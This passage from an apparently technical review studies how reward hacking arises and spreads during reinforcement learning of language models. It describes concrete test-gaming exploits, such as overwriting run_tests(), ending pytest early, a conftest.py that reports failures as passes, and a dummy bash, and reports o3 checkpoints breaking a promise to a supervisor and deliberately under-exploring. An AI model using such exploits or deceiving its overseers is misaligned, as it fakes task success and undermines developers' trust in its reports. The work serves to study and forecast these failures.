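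Because the researchers designed this model to behave as a mixture, it shows that training can select among whole patterns of behavior, but not how often this happens in ordinary models. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training also works through a few shared changes. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured how reinforcement learning changed each weight matrix and kept only the largest component of that change, rescaled to the size of the full change. Adding these components to the original model recovered, on average, about 99% of the gain in reasoning performance. The components also grew almost linearly during training, so the early part of a run was enough to forecast the rest.

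If an exploit's log-odds moved with such a component, they would climb at a steady rate, as they do under the natural gradient, without the long flat stretch. But Cai and colleagues measured reasoning accuracy, and a rare exploit may not lie along the direction that improves reasoning.

Sharing matters most for exploits that work on many tasks. Suppose an exploit works on $M$ prompts and training averages the reward over all of them. If each prompt has its own logit for the exploit, each logit gets $1/M$ of the gradient, but a single shared logit gets all $M$ contributions and rises $M$ times as fast. This may partly explain why starting rates predict onset imperfectly. In the two-answer model, a higher starting rate always means an earlier takeover, but Deng and colleagues found policies that hacked more often before training and reached onset later.

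### Measuring selection in real training runs

One can also measure how training changes a behavior without assuming anything about logits. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do so with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Give each answer a trait score $s$, for instance 1 if it uses an exploit and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average trait level $T$ then changes by

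$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s].$$

The first term, selection, makes the trait spread if answers that have it become more likely. The second term, transmission, covers changes in how a given answer scores on the trait. This term is zero for an exploit, since a program that special-cases the tests does so whichever version of the model wrote it. It can matter for traits defined by the model's internal activations, because the same answer may produce different activations after an update.

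The replicator equation is a special case. If a step of size $\eta$ reweights every answer by $\omega = 1 + \eta(r - J)$, and the exploit has probability $p$ and reward $r_E$, the selection term is $\eta\,p\,(r_E - J)$. The general equation also covers traits that add no reward themselves but tend to occur in rewarded answers. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. In a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, they gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with answer quality and declined when the correlation was negative.

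For their language model test, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90%. With four options, copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns 0.5 on average and guessing earns 0.25, so copying is an exploit for a model that is poor at arithmetic. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update, and the model answered each question eight times. In a separate evaluation, models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.

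The sum of the selection terms closely matched the measured change in suggestion-following. The Price equation is an identity that holds for any training step, so the match shows only that Soubki and colleagues could estimate the terms accurately from a modest number of samples. It doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the change, because computing $\omega$ requires the updated model.

Forecasting a policy's behavior requires an assumption about how rewards change its probabilities. The plain gradient and the natural gradient are two such assumptions. Their predictions differ most for rare behaviors, so a rule that fits common behaviors well could still be far off in predicting when a rare exploit will become dominant.

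Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have developed a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues checked the decomposition on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what the grader will reward and acting on it.

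An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the same prediction. In it, reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. The shared-logit calculation suggests this is because a trick that works in only one of $M$ environments gets $1/M$ of the gradient, while reward-seeking can get a contribution from every environment. Halving reward-seeking's starting probability and doubling the number of environments therefore leaves its initial push about the same relative to that of the single-environment tricks.

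## Exploration: an exploit must be sampled before it can be reinforced

An exact gradient includes every answer the policy could give, however unlikely. Real training estimates the gradient from rollouts, and an exploit that appears in none of them adds nothing to the update. A grader can therefore have a loophole for an entire training run without the policy ever learning to use it.

Such an exploit exists but isn't reachable. Whether an exploit exists depends only on the task and the grader, but whether training can reach it also depends on the initialization, the training procedure and the budget. The distinction matters little in strategic classification, because a best responder finds any exploit worth using.

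### What the existence theorems cover

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a definition of hackability that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $\tilde{J}(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde{J}(\pi') > \tilde{J}(\pi).$$

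Suppose one policy solves 30% of its programming tasks and never special-cases the tests, while another solves 29% and special-cases a further 2%. The first has a higher true reward (0.30 against 0.29) but a lower proxy reward (0.30 against 0.31), so the rewards are hackable on any set of policies that contains both.

The 2026 paper proves that this is almost always the case. Suppose the set contains some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. Then any two rewards are hackable on the set unless one of them is the same for all policies or the two rank all policies identically. The proof compares the directions in which the two rewards rise fastest. Where those directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other, which gives the required pair. If they never differ, the rewards rank all policies alike. Considering only near-optimal policies,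 or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem. (The paper is mainly about agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, and it proves the same result for them.)

Because the theorem covers almost every grader a developer could write, it can't be used to predict which ones a policy will exploit. It would apply equally if the second policy solved 29.9999% of its tasks and special-cased 0.0002%. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a safety concern in practice. Training also follows the gradient of the proxy rather than moving in arbitrary directions, and a small enough step along that gradient also raises the true reward if the proxy's gradient and the true reward's gradient are less than 90 degrees apart. The theorem applies if the two gradients differ in direction at all, even by one degree.

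A more hopeful theorem applies to finite sets of policies, such as those a training run visits. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any such set, under mild conditions, some proxy differs from the true reward without reversing the ranking of any two policies. The 2026 paper adds a condition they missed. But a developer can't use this theorem to choose a safe proxy in advance, because the policies a run visits depend on the proxy.

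### The chance of sampling an exploit

Suppose each rollout uses an exploit with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $n$ rollouts in a run miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the run samples it at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For small $p$ this is close to $1-e^{-pn}$, where $pn$ is the expected number of appearances. If $pn$ is 3, the chance of at least one appearance is about 95%. The table compares a run of 64,000 rollouts (250 steps of 256 rollouts each) with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run of 5.3 million.

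| Exploit's probability per rollout | Chance of appearing in 64,000 rollouts | Chance of appearing in 5.3 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 47% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 6% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.6% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.06% | 5% |

In the shorter run, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10,000 almost certainly appears, while one with a probability of 1 in a million appears in about 6% of runs. Across ten such runs, the chance that at least one samples the rarer exploit is 47%. An exploit that appears once still has to grow from a tiny share of rollouts.

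The number of rollouts that count toward $n$ depends on how many problems the exploit works on. Deng and colleagues used 992 problems for one of their loopholes, so a run of 64,000 rollouts would give each problem about 65. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 on every problem would appear about 64 times. If it worked on only one problem, with the same probability, the run would have a 6% chance of sampling it.

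The formula treats $p$ as fixed, but $p$ changes as the policy does. If progress on faithful solutions halves the probability of the 1-in-100,000 exploit after the first 50 of the 250 steps, the expected number of appearances falls from 0.64 to 0.38, and the chance of sampling it at least once falls from 47% to 32%. Updates on related answers can also raise $p$ before the exploit first appears.

Sampling settings also affect whether an exploit appears in the rollouts. A softmax gives every token some probability, but many samplers keep only the most probable next tokens, up to a total probability called top-p. An exploit that depends on a token outside that set has zero probability of being sampled unless other updates first make the token more likely. Deng and colleagues used a top-p of 0.95. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes unlikely tokens rarer than the model's own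 probabilities imply.

A developer could try to estimate $p$ by sampling the initial policy before training. If 10,000 samples contain no exploit, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is about 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a run of 64,000 rollouts would contain about 19 exploits. Finding no exploits is therefore not very reassuring unless the developer checks at least as many samples as the run will use. Researchers also found in 2026 that they could make models deliberately under-explore, so a behavior's absence from the rollouts doesn't prove that the model is incapable of it.

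### Groups with equal rewards

Even after the policy samples an exploit, GRPO may not reinforce it. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out, if every rollout fails then every $r_i$ and the mean are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the reward contributes nothing to the update for that prompt. The same happens if every rollout passes.

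Groups like this are common when success is rare. Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that if a policy passes 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no pass. At a 10% pass rate, 43% of groups still contain none.

An exploit is therefore reinforced most on tasks that the policy can't yet do honestly, and less as more honest attempts pass. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 uses an exploit to pass a pass/fail grader. The exploit's advantage is 3.9 if the other 15 fail, 1.0 if seven of them pass, about 0.26 if 14 pass, and zero if all 15 pass.

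With partial credit, a group in which no program passes can still change the policy. Deng and colleagues, for example, gave a program 0.5 points for compiling, which could push the policy toward code that compiles. This may make the policy more or less likely to sample an exploit, depending on what the compiling programs look like.

Some training methods give rare successes extra weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the probability $p$ of passing. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims at $\log p$ instead, whose gradient is $\nabla p / p$ and so emphasizes tasks that the policy rarely passes. With $N$ rollouts, the method averages over the successful ones only, and its expected update is

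$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{k}\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

The factor in front of $\nabla p$ is the discovery formula divided by $p$. It is close to $N$ for a very rare success, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it is always 1. The method still gives no update when none of the rollouts passes. Since it doesn't distinguish exploits from solutions, it should speed up rare exploits as much as rare solutions.

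These weights also determine what happens when a developer samples more rollouts per prompt. Suppose all honest attempts fail and the exploit appears much less than once per group on average. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts makes a group about four times as likely to contain the exploit. If training simply averages over the group, but each appearance counts for about a quarter as much, the expected push on the exploit hardly changes. Under GRPO, a single success in a group of $G$ has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, so the expected push roughly doubles. Under the maximum-likelihood method, it roughly quadruples.

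### Enriched sampling

When a model rarely solves a hard problem by itself, developers often give it a hint or part of a solution, sample answers with that help, and then train the model to produce those answers without it. Kim and Barke (2026) analyze how this changes the training update in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*.

Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability of answer $x$ without the hint and $q(x)$ its probability with the hint. If training treats the hinted answers as ordinary rollouts, the expected update is the one that ordinary training would make if the reward were

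$$R'(x) = \frac{q(x)}{\pi(x)}\,R(x).$$

In Kim and Barke's example, two correct answers both earn a reward of 1. The hint raises one answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.10 and lowers the other's from 0.04 to 0.02. This makes their effective rewards 10 and 0.5, a twentyfold difference.

Multiplying each answer's contribution by $\pi(x)/q(x)$ corrects for this by restoring the original expected update, but the corrected update can have high variance. If the hint makes a good answer very rare, most batches won't contain it, and when it does appear it gets a very large weight. In one simulation, the policy began by giving the best answer about 60% of the time, but the enriched sampler almost never gave it. With corrected batches of 16, more than 80% of runs ended with a reward below 0.9 out of 1, compared with 5.5% for batches of 256. Every run without enrichment reached 0.9, although the expected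 update was the same.

Kim and Barke also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 500 hard math problems that it initially solved about 2% of the time. Training without hints concentrated on the few problems where the model already had some success, and left it able to solve fewer problems in repeated attempts than before. Training with hints left it able to solve more, with or without a correction. (They used a resampling technique to keep the corrected weights manageable. In single attempts, the advantage of corrected over unhinted training was not statistically significant.)

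With the correction, training on hinted rollouts reinforces an exploit as much on average as training without hints, but through a small push in every run instead of an occasional large one. Suppose a hint raises an exploit's probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. In 64,000 rollouts, the exploit then appears about 64 times, and uncorrected training reinforces all 64 appearances at full strength. Corrected training gives each one a thousandth of that weight, which adds up to 0.064 full-strength appearances. Without hints, the expected total is also 0.064, but about 94% of runs contain no exploit and the rest nearly always contain one, reinforced at full strength.

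### Predicting onset with SimHack

Discovery, group composition and shared parameters all affect when hacking takes over, and their combined effect would be hard to work out by hand. Deng and colleagues built SimHack to predict the onset of hacking from a few training runs that use less compute. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. Their 325 runs covered 33 training recipes and produced more than 19.3 million rollouts.

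They studied two loopholes. In the "overwrite" version, the prompt mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution but doesn't show it. The policy can write its own `run_tests()`, and the grader accepts the solution if that function passes. In the "lazy" version, the prompt shows a few example tests and asks for minimal code, and the grader accepts any program that passes the examples. A program earns the same 3 points, plus 0.5 for compiling, whether it passes the full tests or only the loophole's weaker check.

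The meaning of onset here depends on how programs are labeled. In the overwrite version, a program that solves the problem still counts as a hack if it includes a `run_tests()` that is too weak. In the lazy version, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every example and none of the other tests. Ordinary incomplete solutions that happen to fit the examples count as "other", along with failures.

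SimHack tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other behavior on each training problem. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities and scores them against the rest of their group, as GRPO does. It then updates $\Delta$, the amount by which training has shifted the logits for correct and hacking behavior on every problem:

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \Delta + \eta\,(A\odot\Delta + b).$$

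Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $A$ strengthens or weakens the shifts that have already happened, and $b$ adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on another. To limit the number of parameters, SimHack gives each behavior on each problem two short lists of numbers, one for how it influences others and one for how others influence it, and fits them to real runs. These influences are a simplified form of the matrix $K$ from the previous section, estimated from behavior alone. The full version of SimHack also smooths the updates over time.

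In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe. Starting from samples of the larger model's behavior before training, they then predicted its onset under eight recipes with different learning rates, problem orders and numbers of rollouts. The average error in the median onset was 11.3%, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset across the recipes was 0.85. Predicting each recipe's onset from five real runs of that recipe gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, since five runs are a noisy sample when onset varies so much. Each run of the larger model also took about 49 GPU-hours, while all ten small runs together took 133.

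The 11.3% probably understates the simulator's error slightly. On the recipe with the lowest learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero, most likely because no run reached onset, in which case the researchers recorded the final step. Without that recipe, the errors are about 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs, so the comparison changes little.

A bigger limitation is that SimHack can only predict the spread of known exploits. It needs a detector that labels the exploit and example runs that show how it spreads. If a behavior never appears when the researchers sample the initial policy, they give it a small positive probability so that its logit is defined. An exploit that starts at 1 in 10 million and one that starts at 1 in a billion could therefore get the same starting probability in the simulator, although the discovery formula gives very different results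 for them.

The initial hacking rate did not determine onset, and some policies that hacked very little at first discovered the exploit and quickly amplified it. More rollouts per prompt could lead to earlier onset, as expected under GRPO. But the researchers measured onset in steps. A step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many rollouts as a step with 16, so onset could come at an earlier step but after more total rollouts.

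Training on easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for the end, when correct solutions are rare and compete less with the exploit. The advantages calculated above for a group of 16 are consistent with this explanation, since an exploit's advantage is largest when the honest attempts in its group fail.

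To look for safer orderings, the researchers simulated a range of candidates and chose four hand-designed curricula. In real training, these produced the 96.6% average delay mentioned earlier, relative to four baselines: random order, easy problems first, hack-prone problems first and hack-prone problems last. The gain over random order alone may be smaller, because the easy-first baseline lowers the baseline average. The chosen curricula also produced slightly more correct, hack-free code before onset, a relative gain of 4.7%. The loopholes were still there, so the benefit is that a developer can do more useful training before having to stop.

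SimHack can also estimate which problems do most to spread hacking to other problems. One of the highest-ranked was a grid-coloring problem. The policy's program for it returned memorized answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. In the lazy version, this sort of hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that passed the examples, but it came to dominate.

### Can training go beyond what the base model samples?

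Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning only makes the existing answers of the base model (the model from which reinforcement learning starts) more likely. If so, a developer could in principle find every reachable exploit by sampling the base model often enough. Most of the evidence comes from math problems, where a correct solution is analogous to an exploit because the policy must sample it before training can reinforce it.

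Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is mostly true. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For one problem, this is the discovery formula with $k$ in place of $n$. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

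Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. When the researchers read the base model's answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They also measured the perplexity of the trained models' answers under the base model, which is how unlikely the text is per token, on average, and the answers looked typical. This test is weaker, partly because it covered only two problems and partly because an average can hide one decisive step. In a 1,000-token answer, a single token with a probability of 1 in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but the base model would still almost never produce that answer.

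The main opposing argument comes from ProRL, a 2025 method for training over thousands of steps. Its developers argue that training for long enough can expand what a model can solve. But Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way stopped improving after about 3,000 steps and then got worse. When they continued training from that point with 512 rollouts per prompt instead of 16, the model began to improve again. They attribute some of the apparent limits of reinforcement learning to sampling too little.

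The analysis tracks how one update changes the total probability of correct tokens. Sampled tokens can only increase this total, but unsampled ones can reduce it, because a correct token that goes unsampled may lose probability to others. A token with probability $p$ contributes $p^2(1-p)^N$ to the unsampled part on average, which shrinks as the number of samples $N$ grows. With 16 samples, a token with a probability of 1% goes unsampled 85% of the time; with 512, it goes unsampled 0.6% of the time. A token with a probability of 1 in a million almost always goes unsampled in both cases. Sampling a rare token as reliably as one twice as likely takes about twice as many rollouts.

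Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller increase, from 8 rollouts to 32. Pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$. They left open whether much larger runs would overtake it. The *BroRL* result doesn't settle the question, because a model can keep getting more accurate without solving anything that its base model couldn't solve in enough attempts.

A controlled experiment suggests that each side is right about different problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes 100-million-parameter models trained from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems, so the researchers knew exactly what the models had seen. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. On those problems, reinforcement learning improved single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128. Reinforcement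 learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost no success. Training at the edge of the model's ability therefore let it reach answers that would hardly ever have appeared in 128 samples from the base model.

The 2026 follow-ups support the view that ordinary training mostly promotes answers the base model already gives. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, although longer training did modestly improve reasoning. Zhou studied problems that a base model solved between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. Ordinary GRPO made some of these unsolvable in practice,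 because updates on other problems made the rare correct answer even rarer while it went unsampled. Keeping the model close to its original behavior on the riskiest problems, those where the base model failed in all eight samples, preserved more of the rare answers and would presumably preserve rare exploits too.

Yue and colleagues use 256 attempts at one problem as a practical approximation of everything a base model can do. That is far too few to reliably find an exploit that works on many tasks. If such an exploit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in each rollout, 256 attempts have a 0.3% chance of finding it, a run of 64,000 rollouts has a 47% chance, and a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would almost certainly find it. A developer who finds no exploit in a few hundred base-model samples per task has therefore learned little about general-purpose exploits, unless there are a great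 many tasks.

A little outside help can also expand the set of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of them, and then ran ordinary GRPO. Over three rounds, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points relative to the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5.

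## How distant exploits come within reach

A few worked solutions from a teacher can bring a hard problem within a policy's reach, and similar help can do the same for an exploit. The policy's earlier training data may have described the exploit. The policy may also first learn an easier exploit that leads to the harder one, develop a habit of working out what the grader checks, or see another agent's work. Each of these can make the exploit far more likely than it was for the original policy working alone, so a developer who samples only that policy will underestimate which exploits training can reach.

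### Knowledge supplied before training

Suppose an exploit takes 40 tokens to write. Since token probabilities multiply, a policy that gives each correct token a probability of 0.7 writes the whole exploit about once in 1.6 million attempts. A policy trained on descriptions of the exploit that gives each token a probability of 0.95 writes it about once in eight. A modest increase in each token's probability can therefore make the whole exploit far more likely. The example is simplified, because real exploits have many variants and a policy that can complete one may still rarely start writing it.

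In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a model this kind of knowledge by describing exploits in synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs. Without such help, the company reportedly had great difficulty getting its models to find exploits there.

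The three exploits target pytest, a common program for running Python tests. A submission can end the test process early with a code that signals success. It can return an object that is treated as equal to anything, so every equality check passes. Or it can include a configuration file, `conftest.py`, that makes pytest report failures as passes.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used the same three exploits with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on documents about the testing environment, then on ordinary instructions, and finally with 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward came from pytest. A stricter evaluator, which blocks all three exploits, measured real success without affecting the reward.

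In all four models, the pass rate under pytest rose above the strict pass rate, and the three exploits accounted for most of the gap. Gemma and Llama mostly ended the test process early, while the larger Qwen model mostly used the configuration file. Any of the three exploits is enough to pass, so this is another tie that a best-response analysis can't resolve.

Training a model on documents about an exploit does not always lead it to learn the exploit during reinforcement learning. In 2026, researchers repeated Anthropic's experiment on open models, using roughly 70,000 synthetic documents they had written. Models trained on these documents named the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, against 0% to 7% for the original models. On programming tasks without hints, the trained models used the exploits very rarely, and the original models never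 did. Reinforcement learning then amplified the exploits in all four runs with Olmo 3 models, but in none of the four with GPT-OSS models. When the prompt also described the exploits, every model learned to use them, even though the prompt asked it not to.

Reading about an exploit isn't always necessary either. In 2026, Redwood Research trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 in a varied collection of exploitable coding environments, with no documents or hints about the exploits. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily, though Kimi found none in one of the environments. GPT-OSS-120b discovered these exploits by itself, yet in another project it failed to learn three exploits it had read about. The two projects differed in their tasks, exploits and training settings, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

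A developer may also supply such knowledge without meaning to. Hu and colleagues treat their documents as a stand-in for the testing documentation that coding models may read in ordinary training. Public discussion of reward hacking could have the same effect.

### Easier exploits as stepping stones

An exploit that the initial policy almost never samples may be close to one that it samples fairly often. In the manipulation-graph example, a grader with partial credit led the policy from special-casing the visible tests to tampering with the test script. Suppose the policy initially tampers with the script in 1 of every 10 million rollouts. At that rate, a run of 64,000 rollouts has a 0.6% chance of including any tampering. But if the policy has learned to special-case the tests by halfway through the run, and now tampers in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts, the remaining 32,000 rollouts have a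 96% chance of including tampering.

This route closes if special-casing already earns full marks, because a rollout that tampers with the script has no advantage over the others in its group. A curriculum can reopen it by moving the policy to tasks where special-casing no longer works.

Denison and colleagues trained language models on such a curriculum in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the sequence runs from simple forms of specification gaming, where a model satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose, to manipulation of the reward channel. The survey presents the result as direct evidence that flawed graders can teach a model a reusable way to exploit rewards.

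Later work suggests that how much learning one exploit helps with the next depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty grader. The easiest requires only a particular string in a comment. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used held-out exploits significantly more often, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. Qwen models did so only when the prompt asked, so fine-tuning had apparently given them some general skill at exploiting graders without making them more likely to use it unprompted.

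Redwood Research encouraged exploration with a curriculum that changed the mix of environments as the models mastered some of them. In one environment, many of the tests were impossible to overwrite or special-case, and the designers expected the model would have to reason about each problem to evade them. GPT-OSS-120b instead learned to replace bash, the program that runs commands, with a dummy that always reports success. That exploit is much further from an honest attempt than special-casing is. But without a comparison run that lacked the easier exploits, nobody can tell how much those exploits helped the model find this one.

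A stepping stone can also lie in a different task. Among the problems that Deng and colleagues' simulator ranked as most likely to spread hacking, the second was one where the policy's program returned 0 for an input of 1 and otherwise just returned its input. A policy can easily stumble on a shortcut like that. Reinforcing it could then bring hacking within reach on problems where the policy would rarely have found an exploit unaided. (Their easy-first curriculum is a different matter. It started with problems that were easy to solve honestly, which need not be the ones that are easy to exploit.)

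### Searching for exploits within one answer

In the cases so far, training could reinforce an exploit only after the policy happened to sample it. A policy that reasons about its grader can do some of the searching itself. Within one rollout, a model with tools can read the test script, look for a weakness, try an exploit and keep whatever passes. Training then only has to reinforce the habit of looking for weaknesses.

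Suppose an ordinary rollout finds a certain exploit once in a million attempts, but one rollout in 1,000 first works out what the grader checks, and half of those find the exploit. The exploit then appears about once in 2,000 rollouts, or 500 times as often. Each of these successes also reinforces the habit of working out what the grader checks, which may help with other graders. Thousands of small training steps can therefore produce a policy that finds a good exploit the first time it encounters a new grader, much as a best responder would.

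Ordinary rewards don't reveal whether a policy has this habit, because when the grader rewards what the user wants, a policy that cares about the grader behaves like one that cares about the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these policies by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on documents in which graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is favoring the grader's preferences over the user's. The documents described what graders and users prefer but not how AI models behave, so they gave the model no example of favoring the grader to imitate.

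The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They used three choices of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. To test every pair of authorities in both directions, they fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint and evaluated them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints followed the grader more, while the outcomes of conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

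They then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were swapped.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
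| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on a rule it had only read about and had never been rewarded for following. Gradient adaptation as described so far would need many rollouts scored under the new rule to produce such a change. In this scenario, at least, further reinforcement learning seems to have moved the policy closer to being a best responder.

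A best responder must also find the highest-scoring behavior, and siding with the grader doesn't guarantee that. Højmark and colleagues tested Redwood Research's two reward-hacking models on comprehensions and loops. Training on reward hacking had raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Yet Redwood's own tests showed that the models often searched badly in unfamiliar environments. They tried the first exploit they thought of and stopped, or misjudged what the reward depended on. In a maze task, they could have found the reward function by looking through the files. They rarely found it, but when they did, they exploited it successfully. A slight penalty on long answers during training may have discouraged them from exploring.

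Reasoning about graders can also increase without much successful hacking. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied the same o3 run. On alignment evaluations, the share of rollouts where the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often, but the rate of successful reward hacking across the training environments stayed very low. If the policy can't find a loophole in a grader, reasoning about the grader may only lead it to do the task.

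Conversely, as Højmark and colleagues stress, a policy can earn high rewards consistently without reasoning about reward at all. In the extreme case, it could memorize a good action for every training task. More realistically, it might learn to always mark difficult tests to be skipped, which is reward hacking without reward-seeking. A policy that has only this trick will fail when a grader stops accepting it, whereas a reward-seeking policy would look for another. The two policies can earn identical rewards during training, but a best-response model will predict only the reward-seeking policy's behavior under a new grader.

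### When varied training favors reward-seeking

The toy model mentioned earlier, in which diverse training favors reward-seeking, treats the matter as a race. In each environment, a rollout reasons about reward with probability $p$ and otherwise relies on habits suited to that environment. If reward-seeking rollouts earn $s$ on average and the others earn $l$, the expected reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l.$$

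Training can change all three quantities. The log-odds of reward-seeking rise at the rate $p(1-p)(s-l)$, so reward-seeking spreads only while it scores higher than the habits. Meanwhile, the habits improve, mostly because nearly all rollouts use them.

In a simplified version, suppose reward-seeking always earns 0.5, the habits earn 0.1 at first, and one rollout in 1,000 is initially reward-seeking. With a single environment, the habits catch up after about 13 units of time. Reward-seeking has hardly grown by then, and it declines afterward.

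Now suppose there are $M$ environments, each with its own habits. As in the shared-logit calculation, the common tendency to reason about reward gets $M$ pushes for every one that a local habit gets. If it starts at $p_0$, and $T$ is the time at which the habits catch up, it can reach half of all rollouts by then only if

$$M\int_0^T (s-l)\,dt \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

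The right-hand side is the waiting-time expression from the two-answer example. The integral is about 3.6 with these numbers, so reward-seeking needs about 285 environments. If it starts out ten times rarer, it needs about 2,800. (In the full model, reward-seeking rollouts also get better with practice, which lowers these thresholds.)

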